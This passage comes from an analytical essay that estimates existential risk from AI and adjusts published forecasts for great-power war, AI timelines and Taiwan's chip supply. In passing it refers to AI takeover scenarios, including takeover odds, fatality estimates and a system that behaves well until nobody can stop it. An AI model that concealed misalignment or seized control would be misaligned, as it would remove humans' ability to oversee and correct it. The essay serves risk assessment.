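| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover | 3 years | Companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |

### Converting them to one quantity

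The 10% from the expert panel, the 10% from Hubinger and the 10% from Christiano have almost nothing in common except the digits.

The level of AI risk depends on which outcome is being measured. A death toll is a poor proxy for existential catastrophe, because an AI-related disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to rebuild, while a takeover could permanently end human control without killing anybody. The tournament gives a rough idea of the gap between catastrophe and extinction. The experts' figure for extinction is a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is just under a fifth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with around a 25% chance of literal extinction. Nothing suggests that Hubinger thinks the same, but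 if he did, an extinction risk above 10% would imply a takeover risk above 40%. Existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines it is closer to takeover than to extinction, because a permanent loss of control would usually mean a permanent loss of potential.

The word "catastrophic" is especially likely to mislead. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the threshold for "catastrophic" included a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, either of which would hardly register on the scale used here.

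Horizon and condition go together. A forecast for a fixed period has to be divided by the chance that advanced AI arrives in that period, which turns Ord's 10% for the century into 20%. The same step changes Christiano's one-year figure a great deal. He told Patel that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. At that pace he puts takeover at significantly more than 10%, so if takeover requires superintelligence,

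$$\text{AI risk} > \frac{10\%}{1/3} = 30\%.$$

Hubinger's figure would stay near 10% if he is almost sure that dangerously capable AI will arrive within ten years, but would double to about 20% if he thinks the chance of that is 50%.

The panel's rapid scenario comes close to the right condition because it assumes very capable AI by 2030. The slow scenario is harder to use because AI that is only an assistant in 2030 may still become much more capable by 2060, so the 2% mixes futures with and without advanced AI. For a reader who expects rapid progress, the 10% is the better starting point. The panel also answered before OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano counts those results among the things that changed his mind.

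The fivefold difference between the two scenarios also means that AI risk and the AI timeline are not independent choices. Half the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Most were junior AI professionals who had chosen to take part, so their answers are weak evidence about AI. But the answers do suggest that very few people combine a low estimate of AI risk with a short timeline.

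### Reasons for a low figure

Some of the optimists on the 2026 panel expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a disaster kills a tenth of humanity. The panel's median expert does consider smaller disasters likely, giving a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The optimists' argument works well for accidents and misuse that grow gradually. It is weaker for a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, and weaker still if the first warning comes only a few months before the last chance to act.

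Another approach is to estimate the risk from history, as Freitas-Groff did in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He looked for reference classes, meaning sets of past events similar enough to AGI that their frequency can serve as a starting figure. Earlier inventions that people might have feared would end humanity did not do so, and other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids, turn out to be very improbable. But many large animals died out soon after humans reached their territory. Depending on how he weighted such cases, the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His starting figures for the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would control were much higher, at 5% to 60%. He expects existential risk to fall between his figures for extinction and those for control of resources. This history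 supports neither near-certain doom nor dismissing the problem, and the answer depends mostly on how closely AI resembles a new species.

Other sceptics doubt that AI will advance so quickly. Rendall and colleagues name the philosopher David Thorstad and the writer Tom Reed as perhaps the strongest critics of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. Rendall and colleagues also report the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. That is a reason to expect more time to correct problems, though people could still lose control of AI gradually.

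Many AI researchers doubt that AI will seek power. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some leading systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one with a median answer below even odds. More than half of those asked also thought that public concern about AI risk comes largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. But the median probability of extremely bad outcomes across all respondents was still 5%, so these doubts lower the estimate but don't bring it close to zero.

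Forecasting records have not settled the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate. This removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' low figures, but it doesn't favour the experts' high ones, because accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy about 2100. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked on the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Their definition covered only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, so it excluded an AI takeover that left people alive and prosperous.

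### Taking war out of the starting figure

A forecaster's estimate of AI risk, say 10%, should already account for war, because it averages over futures with and without a great-power war. Treating that 10% as the risk in a peaceful world and then adding more for war would count war's effect twice.

Let $p$ be the chance of a great-power war early enough to affect advanced AI, $r_{\text{war}}$ the AI risk with such a war and $r_{\text{peace}}$ the AI risk without one. The published figure $r$ is their average:

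$$r = p\,r_{\text{war}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{peace}}.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $p$ is 20% and that war doubles AI risk. Then

$$10\% = 0.2 \times 2\,r_{\text{peace}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{peace}} = 1.2\,r_{\text{peace}},$$

so the peacetime risk is 8.3%, the risk with a war is 16.7%, and war's contribution is the 1.7 points between 8.3% and the published 10%. Without the correction, war would appear to raise AI risk from 10% to 20% and contribute 2 points, for a total of 12%. But the forecaster said 10%.

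If war has probability $p$ and multiplies AI risk by $k$, the uncorrected method overstates war's contribution by a factor of $1 + p(k-1)$, which is 1.2 in the example. If war has even odds and triples the risk, the factor is 2, and the correction lowers war's contribution from 10 percentage points to 5. The correction hardly matters for a one-year forecast like Christiano's, because war is so unlikely in any single year. Founders Pledge's one-in-three chance of war per century is about 0.4% a year if the chance is constant, and even a tenfold multiplier would then produce an error of less than 4%.

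The correction assumes that forecasters considered war, and often there is no way to tell whether they did. Members of the 2026 panel commonly named autonomous or AI-assisted military systems as a source of smaller disasters, so some of them were thinking about war. Grace and colleagues did not tell respondents to assume peace when asking about extremely bad outcomes. When asking about dates, however, they told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those dates exclude any war that stops research. If a forecaster ignored war, the published figure is already the peacetime risk and needs no correction. Both cases are easy to calculate. In the first example, the results are 1.7 and 2 points, a trivial difference compared with the disagreement over AI risk itself.

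Some panel members attributed a large share of all catastrophic risk to AI because they think AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Their "AI-related" figures may therefore include pandemics or nuclear wars in which AI played a part. Someone who treats such a figure as the risk from AI alone, and then adds war's nuclear and biological risk from another source, could count the same deaths twice.

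### Why a fixed multiplier fails at high risk

Doubling is harmless at 1% and impossible at 60%, where it would give 120%. An odds ratio avoids this. The odds of an event with probability $r$ are $r/(1-r)$, so a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2 turns those into 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18%. In general, for an odds ratio $\theta$,

$$r_{\text{war}} = \frac{\theta\,r_{\text{peace}}}{1 + (\theta - 1)\,r_{\text{peace}}}.$$

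The last column below assumes a 20% chance of a war early enough to matter.

| AI risk in peacetime | If war doubles the risk | If war doubles the odds | Points added if war happens | War's contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 2% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 20% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 40% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 100% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 3.3 |
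| 90% | Impossible | 94.7% | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 99% | Impossible | 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The odds ratio of 2 is an illustrative assumption. Nobody has measured how much a great-power war would change the odds of an AI catastrophe, and no evidence shows that the ratio would be the same at every level of risk. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. War adds the most risk when peacetime risk is moderate, because a very low risk stays low after its odds are multiplied and a very high risk has little room to rise. The increase is largest at a peacetime risk of about 41% if the ratio is 2, and about 37% if it is 3.

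Someone nearly certain of doom should therefore give war little weight, because the quantity at issue is how much existential risk would fall without war. With a one-in-five chance of war, it would fall by about 0.9 percentage points for a pessimist who starts at 90%, compared with 1.6 for someone who starts at 10%. One could object that the pessimist should care about war more than anybody, because war cuts their chance of survival almost in half, from 10% to 5.3%, but that is a relative change in survival rather than the absolute fall in risk estimated here.

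Both corrections can be made together. If the published AI risk is 10%, the chance of war is 20% and the odds ratio is 2, the equation for the average gives a risk of 8.6% in peacetime and 15.8% with a war. War therefore contributes 1.4 percentage points, the difference between 10% and 8.6%.

The reasons for an estimate of AI risk may matter as much as the estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 90% because they think controlling superintelligence is almost technically impossible should expect war to change the risk very little, and should use an odds ratio near 1. Christiano's estimates depend heavily on whether developers slow down, so he should use a much larger odds ratio if he thinks a war would stop them from doing so. An optimist whose low estimate depends on governments responding to early disasters should also use a much larger ratio if war would prevent that response.

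A reader with no settled view could use peacetime values of 1%, 10% and 50% in the rest of the calculation. The lowest is near the sceptical forecasts, the middle one is near the AI researchers' estimates and the panel's rapid scenario, and the highest is for readers who find Christiano persuasive. It is better to calculate war's contribution at each value and then average the results than to average the values first. Suppose someone gives equal weight to 1% and 50% because they think AI will be either easy or hard to control but can't tell which. The average is 25.5%, and with an odds ratio of 2, war would add 15 percentage points to it. When calculated separately, war adds 1 point if control is easy and 16.7 if it is hard, which averages just under 9.

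## Setting the dates: how likely war is to come before advanced AI

War affects AI differently before and after advanced AI arrives, so the AI timeline has to be compared with the likely date of a war. Current forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI range from next year to the second half of the century. Forecasts of war vary less, and a short formula combines the two kinds of forecast to give the chance that war comes first.

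### From next year to mid-century

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives late dates for AGI. If it arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

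Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company is now improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz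 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about AI that fully takes over its own improvement.

The direction of METR's finding is more certain than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and of 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. The AI Futures Project's forecasts can move by a year in three months, and could later move back. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely.

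The panel's dates are probably too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts had underestimated it less. The panel's median expert, for example, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Underestimating progress on software tasks doesn't prove that 2050 is too late for every occupation, but it is a reason to move the date earlier, and the panel answered six months before METR published its assessment.

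Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. The institute's definition of AGI covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. The same median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, two decades before AGI. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore exist long before the institute's AGI, although Lifland and colleagues expect AGI to follow soon after because automated research would speed up the remaining progress.

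The comparison with war should use the date after which more care no longer helps. That is the date when AI research becomes automated if the fear is that people will lose control while AI is improving itself, or a date closer to the institute's if the fear is a gradual handover of the economy.

### The chance of war per year

Stephen Clare, in the 80,000 Hours guide, puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. To compare this with an AI timeline, it helps to turn it into a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. If the rate $h$ is constant, the chance of getting through $T$ years without a war is $e^{-hT}$. Setting that to two thirds gives

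$$h = \frac{-\ln(2/3)}{T} = \frac{0.405}{T}.$$

Clare also describes the period as "roughly the next 30 years", which gives a rate of 1.35% a year. Counting from the end of 2026 to 2050 gives 1.7%, so 1.5% is a fair middle value.

The historical rate is slightly higher, at about 2% a year, since great powers have fought about two wars a century over the past 500 years. At that rate, the eighty years of peace since World War II had about a 20% chance of happening by luck, so they are only modest evidence that the danger has fallen. Clare's plausible range of 10% to 50% for the coming decades corresponds to about 0.4% to 2.6% a year if it also runs to 2050. Founders Pledge's estimate of one in three over a century is about 0.4% a year, the bottom of that range. Clare's earlier model assumed a 35% chance by 2100, or about 0.55% a year, so his later figure gives nearly the same chance of war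 over a third of the time.

Newer crowd forecasts are higher for the next few years. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that users of the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 37%.

The 1.5% rate covers any direct war between great powers, and Clare expects the next one to cause fewer than a million casualties. Some of these wars, such as a brief naval battle, might barely affect AI development. The rate for wars large enough to affect it is therefore lower than 1.5%, unless even a small war would cut off the supply of chips.

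### Which comes first

Suppose advanced AI also has a constant rate of arrival, $k$. If the median wait is $m$ years, then $e^{-km} = 1/2$, so $k = \ln 2 / m$. The chance that neither war nor AI has come by time $t$ is $e^{-(h+k)t}$, and the chance that war then breaks out in the next short interval $dt$ is $h\,dt$. Adding up all the moments at which war could come first gives

$$P(\text{war first}) = \int_0^\infty h\,e^{-(h+k)t}\,dt = \frac{h}{h+k}.$$

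If war has a constant annual hazard $h$ and advanced AI a constant annual hazard $k$, the odds that war comes first are $h$ to $k$. A median of 25 years until advanced AI implies that $k$ is 2.8% a year. With $h$ at 1.5% a year, the probability that war comes first is 1.5/(1.5 + 2.8), or 35%.

| Median years to advanced AI | War first, at 0.4% a year | War first, at 1.5% a year | War first, at 2.6% a year | War first and AI by 2100, at 1.5% a year |
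|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| 25 | 13% | 35% | 48% | 25% |
| 50 | 22% | 52% | 65% | 21% |
| 75 | 30% | 62% | 74% | 17% |

The one-year row is close to the view of Lifland and colleagues, and the 25-year row is close to that of the panel's median expert. That expert also gives a one-in-five chance of no AGI this century. Including that chance moves the median date for AGI into the late 2050s and makes the chance that war comes first about 40%.

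The last column shows the chance that war comes first and advanced AI still arrives by 2100. This chance rises and then falls as the median AI timeline lengthens, because short timelines leave little time for a war before AI, and long ones leave little time for AI to arrive between the war and 2100. The peak is at a median of about 25 years, so moving the AI date earlier raises the chance for someone who starts with a median of 75 years and lowers it for someone who starts with 10.

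It is unrealistic to assume that the chance of advanced AI is the same every year, but the resulting error is small, and the choice of war rate matters far more. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly 25 years, the probability that war comes first would be 31% instead of 35%, and if it were certain to arrive in exactly five years, 7% instead of 10%.

If the timeline itself is uncertain, the chance that war comes first is the average of the chances under each possible timeline. Suppose someone gives equal weight to median timelines of 5 and 50 years. The chance that war comes first is 10% with the shorter timeline and 52% with the longer one, which averages to 31%. Putting their overall median of 13 years into the formula gives 22%, which is too low because most of the chance of an earlier war comes from the futures in which AI is slow.

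If timelines are short, a shooting war probably won't come before advanced AI. Suppose AI risk is 10% in peacetime and a war would double the odds, adding 8.2 percentage points. Wars before advanced AI would then contribute 2.9 points if the median time to advanced AI is 25 years, 0.8 if it is 5 years, and less than 0.2 if it is 1 year. Ord's estimate seems to include roughly 1.2 points from war's effect on AI risk. If the chance of war is one in ten, a war would have to raise AI risk by 12 points to contribute that much.

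Anyone who expects advanced AI soon and still thinks great-power rivalry makes it much more dangerous must be thinking mainly of tension, or of a war that breaks out in the last few years of development. Tension can add risk without a war. If war has a one-in-ten chance of coming before advanced AI, hostility that already exists adds as much risk as war does, even if its effect on AI risk is only a tenth as large. That risk is counted under tension rather than war, so a short timeline can leave war's own contribution small while great-power hostility remains a serious danger.

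### How long a war's influence lasts

The figures for long timelines give the same weight to every war that comes before advanced AI. For example, a war in 2035 counts fully towards the danger from AI built in 2070, even though most of the people who fought in it would have retired by then.

Some effects of war last for decades. 80,000 Hours argues that even a war on the scale of World War II could reshape international institutions and the balance of power for a very long time. The main victors of that war still hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council eight decades later. But hostility can fade much faster than institutions do. The United States signed a security treaty with Japan only six years after defeating it. A hurried safety test or a shortage of chips would matter even less to engineers working 35 years later. If a war's effect on AI risk halved every ten years, 9% of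 it would remain after 35 years, compared with 55% if it halved every forty years.

A war's lasting effects need not be harmful. Governments founded the United Nations after World War II, and the survivors of another world war might agree to control AI together. Someone who expects a 2035 war to still matter in 2070 therefore also needs to estimate whether it would raise or lower existential risk.

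A simple way to include fading is to count only wars that begin within $N$ years before advanced AI arrives. With the same constant rates, the chance of at least one such war is

$$\frac{h}{h+k}\left(1 - e^{-(h+k)N}\right).$$

| Median years to advanced AI | Any earlier war counts | Only wars in the last 25 years count | Only wars in the last 10 years count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 8% |
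| 25 | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| 50 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| 75 | 62% | 28% | 13% |

If a war's influence lasts only ten years, a person with a 75-year median for advanced AI should use a 13% probability of war instead of 62%. Beyond the first couple of decades, a longer timeline makes an earlier war more likely, but it only slightly raises the chance of a war in the ten years before advanced AI. For a person with a 5-year median, how long the influence lasts makes almost no difference.

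### Wars that have nothing to do with AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasts neglect war, and that most of them assume any conflict over Taiwan would be largely about AI. In *AI 2027*, for example, China's leaders consider an invasion or blockade only in response to the American lead in computing power. But China also has reasons to act that are unrelated to AI. Its armed forces reportedly aim to be ready by their centenary in 2027, slower growth and an ageing population may weaken the country later, and Xi Jinping may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. A war could therefore start years before the American or Chinese government takes AGI seriously.

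The essay says forecasting models can leave out such shocks, but that forecasters should say so clearly, estimate how likely the shocks are, and publish separate timelines for a world at war. AI Futures Project has since done the first of these. In August 2026 it said it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for slowdowns, and that from then on they would describe progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes delays from war. Its update doesn't give a probability of war or a timeline for a world at war.

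The argument is weaker for people with very short timelines, as the essay concedes. It appeared when some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* expected superintelligence in the 2030s, and they have since moved their dates much closer. But a high near-term rate of war partly offsets this. If half of all invasions of Taiwan would bring in the United States, as McGuire assumed, Manifold's 37% chance of an invasion implies a great-power war rate of about 5% a year until 2030. At that rate, the probability that war comes before advanced AI is about 25% for someone with a median AI timeline of 5 years, and about 7% for someone with a median of 1 year. These figures are probably too high, since the essay calls the market's 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 "maybe a bit high". A rate inferred from one dispute over four years is also weak evidence about the 2040s. Still, a chance of between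 10% and 25% is too large to leave out of a five-year AI forecast without comment.

### When the two dates affect each other

The date of war and the date of AI are not independent, although the arithmetic so far has treated them as if they were. One commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, an online post about a Taiwan war that merges with wars in Ukraine and Iran, expects a war to delay dangerous AI significantly in both China and the United States.

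Such a delay doesn't affect the chance that war comes first, because it starts only after war has begun. The formula therefore needs only the rate at which AI would arrive *while peace lasts*. The delay does leave more years between the war and AI, and it makes AI less likely to arrive by 2100. With a 25-year median, a war that set AI back by ten years would lower the 25% in the table's last column to 22%.

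The formula needs a date for advanced AI that assumes no war. The AI Futures Project makes that assumption, but it also assumes that governments and companies don't slow AI down in peacetime, so someone who expects a slowdown should use a later date. The institute's panel gave unconditional forecasts, which may already allow for delays from war. If they do, the panel's median is slightly too late for the formula, and the resulting chance that war comes first is slightly too high.

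Hostility between great powers can bring both dates forward by making war more likely and by making governments spend more on AI. If it raised both rates in the same proportion, the chance that war comes first would not change, since $h/(h+k)$ depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $k$. If hostility raises the rate of war proportionally more than it speeds up AI, as it might when companies are already building as fast as they can, the chance that war comes first rises.

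For short timelines, the most important dependence is AI's effect on the chance of war, because a state that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage may attack. Suppose advanced AI is exactly five years away, and the annual rate of war is 1.5% for the first two years and 5% for the last three. The chance of war before AI is then 16%, compared with 7% if the rate stays at 1.5%. Most of that 16% comes from wars in the final three years, when a war would have the least time to delay AI and AI developers would be under the most pressure to hurry.

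## War before advanced AI: delay against a harder race

A great-power war before advanced AI is built could raise AI risk by making hostile governments rush to build it, or lower the risk by destroying the chip factories that AI depends on and so delaying it. A war over Taiwan would probably do both. Earlier examples assumed that war doubles the odds of an AI catastrophe, but the odds could fall instead if a Taiwan war delayed AI for long enough and people used the time well.

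### Where AI chips come from

AI companies train and run their systems on advanced chips, nearly all of which come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips other firms have designed, in plants called fabs. The Hilltop (2026), citing the US International Trade Administration, puts Taiwan's share at over 90% of leading-edge chip manufacturing and over 60% of all foundry revenue. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market at over 78%. The leading-edge share matters more for AI because the foundry figures include many less advanced chips.

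TSMC is slowly moving some production to Arizona. Its first fab there is ramping up, and the second and third were due to receive equipment in late 2026 and September 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The site already supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year (AppleInsider, 2026, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year*). In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned US investment to $265 billion, which is meant to pay for 12 fabrication and packaging plants (Department of Commerce, 2026, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*).

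Forecasts differ on how far this will reduce the dependence on Taiwan. President Trump predicts a 50% US share of chips. Taiwan's economy minister replied that the United States could never match the 16 plants that TSMC is building or planning in Taiwan (TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026)). In January, before the latest expansion, the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expected less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production processes to be in the United States by 2029 (IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026)). TSMC plans to make over 30% of its most advanced chips in Arizona eventually (Zuhair's *TSMC Eager to Build an Independent Chip Supply Chain in the U.S*). Even if it meets that target, a war could cut off more than half of its most advanced output.

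A war that doesn't reach the main AI chip factories might barely delay AI. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), even a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't interrupt AI chip production. TSMC spent under 3% of its 2024 revenue on electricity, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its fabs. A great-power war in eastern Europe or the Himalayas could therefore cause a lot of hostility, with little delay in AI to offset it.

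### What a war would do to the supply

China could destroy the fabs with missiles without invading, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out. If it did invade, Taiwan might disable them first. Yadav and Reason, in *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics*, doubt that Taiwan would demolish its fabs, because that would ruin its economy and probably wouldn't stop the invasion. They find quiet sabotage of key equipment more credible. They think an evacuation of the most important engineers is unlikely, partly because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable ones in advance.

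Intact fabs could also stop working, for example if neon gas runs out, suppliers remotely disable the software in their machines, or TSMC's staff refuse to work for an occupier (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*). Even a peaceful takeover could scare off investment in new fabs.

Estimates of the recovery time run from 20 months to 15 years. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites both, the first as the time other firms would need to catch up with TSMC and the second as the time world microprocessor production might stay at early-2000s levels. Catching up with TSMC's technology is a much smaller task than replacing its output, suppliers and engineers, which explains part of the gap. The 15-year figure also dates from before the Arizona fab was making chips, and it now looks too pessimistic. The Taiwanese researcher Scott Huang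 said in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* that one missile on a key site in Hsinchu would probably make it impossible to get a new iPhone for three years.

The supply of AI chips might recover sooner than the supply of phone chips, because AI chips are so profitable that their buyers could outbid most others for whatever the surviving fabs produce. As an illustration, suppose AI used a third of leading-edge production before the war and 10% of production survived. If AI got all the surviving production, the supply of AI chips would fall by 70%, rather than the 90% it would fall if AI kept its one-third share.

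A shortage of new chips also doesn't stop AI research, because existing data centres keep running and researchers keep finding better algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of past progress to algorithms and half to more computing power. If computing power stopped growing for three years while algorithms improved at the usual rate, AI would therefore be delayed by a year and a half. By the same reasoning, the 20-month estimate implies a delay of 10 months, and the 15-year estimate one of seven and a half years. The true delays would be somewhat longer, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

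### War as something that derails AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat war purely as an obstacle to AI. They multiply the chances of ten steps that they think must all happen for AI to do most human work cheaply by 2043, and get 0.4%. Recent progress makes that result look far too low, but the step for war can be judged separately. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, assuming that the world is on course for such AI, and the chance that the war pushes it past 2042 at 75%:

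$$40\% \times 75\% = 30\%,$$

which leaves a 70% chance that war doesn't derail AI in time. The 40% works out at about 2.7% a year, slightly above the top of the range that Clare considers plausible for great-power war. It includes invasions of Taiwan in which the United States doesn't fight.

One reader replied that the authors relied too heavily on TSMC, since Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind and Intel perhaps two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung to make its best chips. Sanders answered that the authors expected a delay of a handful of years and had never assumed that AI was impossible without TSMC. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, redesign its chips for a different manufacturing process and fix the early faults, and somebody would have to build new fabs to replace the lost volume. The reader accepted that a delay of a couple of years could push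 AI past 2043 if AI was otherwise likely to arrive just before then.

The reader's objection is weakest on spare capacity. By mid-2026 TSMC was at full capacity and its customers were already turning to Samsung, according to Semafor's *Samsung chips enjoy sales boost as TSMC hits production capacity*, so Samsung would have less room to take over TSMC's orders in a war.

The 75% is the chance of missing a 2043 deadline, so it can't be reused for other timelines. A two-year delay makes AI miss that deadline if it was due in 2042 but not if it was due in 2032. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the chance of derailment. The 75% also doesn't measure whether AI that arrives late is safer.

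### The race afterwards

A war would probably slow AI development in both the United States and China, but it is hard to predict whether it would narrow the gap between them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its lead in computing power. China also depends on Taiwanese chips, and in a war the United States would stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have Intel and the fab in Arizona. China would keep most of its own fabs unless somebody bombed them, but they are not yet very competitive. Lawfare describes China's effort to expand domestic production and build data centres as a mixed success so far.

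Suppose the United States starts the war with 10 units of computing power and China with 2, a ratio of five to one. If American fabs add 1 unit a year and Chinese fabs add half a unit, the ratio after four years is 14 to 4, or 3.5 to one. If American fabs add 2 units a year and Chinese fabs only 0.2, the ratio is 18 to 2.8, or more than six to one. The longer the outage lasts, the closer the ratio gets to that of the two countries' home production, so the American lead depends on how fast each country can build fabs.

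The fabs could also survive and become part of a settlement. China might use a blockade to extract concessions, and the United States might agree to loosen export controls or share chipmaking technology, especially if its leaders did not yet take advanced AI seriously. This is probably the worst outcome for AI risk, because the race would be closer and AI would hardly be delayed.

| What happens to the fabs | Delay to AI | Effect on the race |
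|---|---|---|
| Fighting destroys them | Probably years, for both countries | Depends on who rebuilds faster |
| They survive but stop working | Months to years | Depends on who rebuilds faster |
| China captures them and keeps them running | Little for China, more for the United States | China catches up or moves ahead |
| A settlement gives China access | Little for either country | China catches up |

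Emergency military funding would shorten any delay. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model on older chips would cost at most 10 to 20 times as much as on the newest ones. A government at war might pay that even though a company would hesitate, particularly if the government thought AI could decide the outcome. Lien expects disruption to Taiwan's chip production to cut global GDP by 6% to 10%. Private investors would then have less to spend, so more of the money for AI would come from defence ministries.

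Military funding would probably bring secrecy. If leaders saw AI as a military prize during the war, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts secret programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, attacks on data centres, and little room for safety research or coordination. It adds that enough sabotage by both sides could significantly delay AGI. Yadav and Reason expect Western developers to take more risks if China looks competitive, and Chinese regulators to struggle to keep up if China controls TSMC.

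The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has considered whether even a nuclear war might improve humanity's chances of survival by stopping AI before it becomes dangerous. He thinks this is possible in theory but unlikely. Most people and most technology would probably survive such a war, so the survivors could return to building AI. They would be more hostile and more afraid of each other than before, with stronger reasons to rush and less interest in pausing or taking care.

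His argument is persuasive about motives, but it is weaker if rebuilding takes decades, because the hostility might fade before advanced AI arrives. A war over Taiwan without nuclear weapons would probably cause a shorter delay, so the hostility would still be fresh.

### The objection to McGuire's estimate

McGuire's estimate for an invasion of Taiwan includes lost cooperation on AI but not the effect on chip supply. Ryan Greenblatt objected that this leaves out the most important effects. He saw AI as the dominant source of catastrophic risk over the relevant period and thought a large change in chip supply would substantially change the situation. He did not claim to know the right estimate, and he thought it unclear even whether an invasion would make a deal on AI less likely. Another commenter agreed that the effect of chip supply on AI timelines could go in either direction and probably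 outweighs everything else.

One reply described two opposing effects of destroying the fabs. It might delay AI by a couple of years, which people worried about AI usually welcome because it gives them more time for safety work. But once the supply chain recovered, China might have a larger share of the best chips than before, and a closer race would be more dangerous. The reply did not estimate the net effect.

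### A break-even calculation

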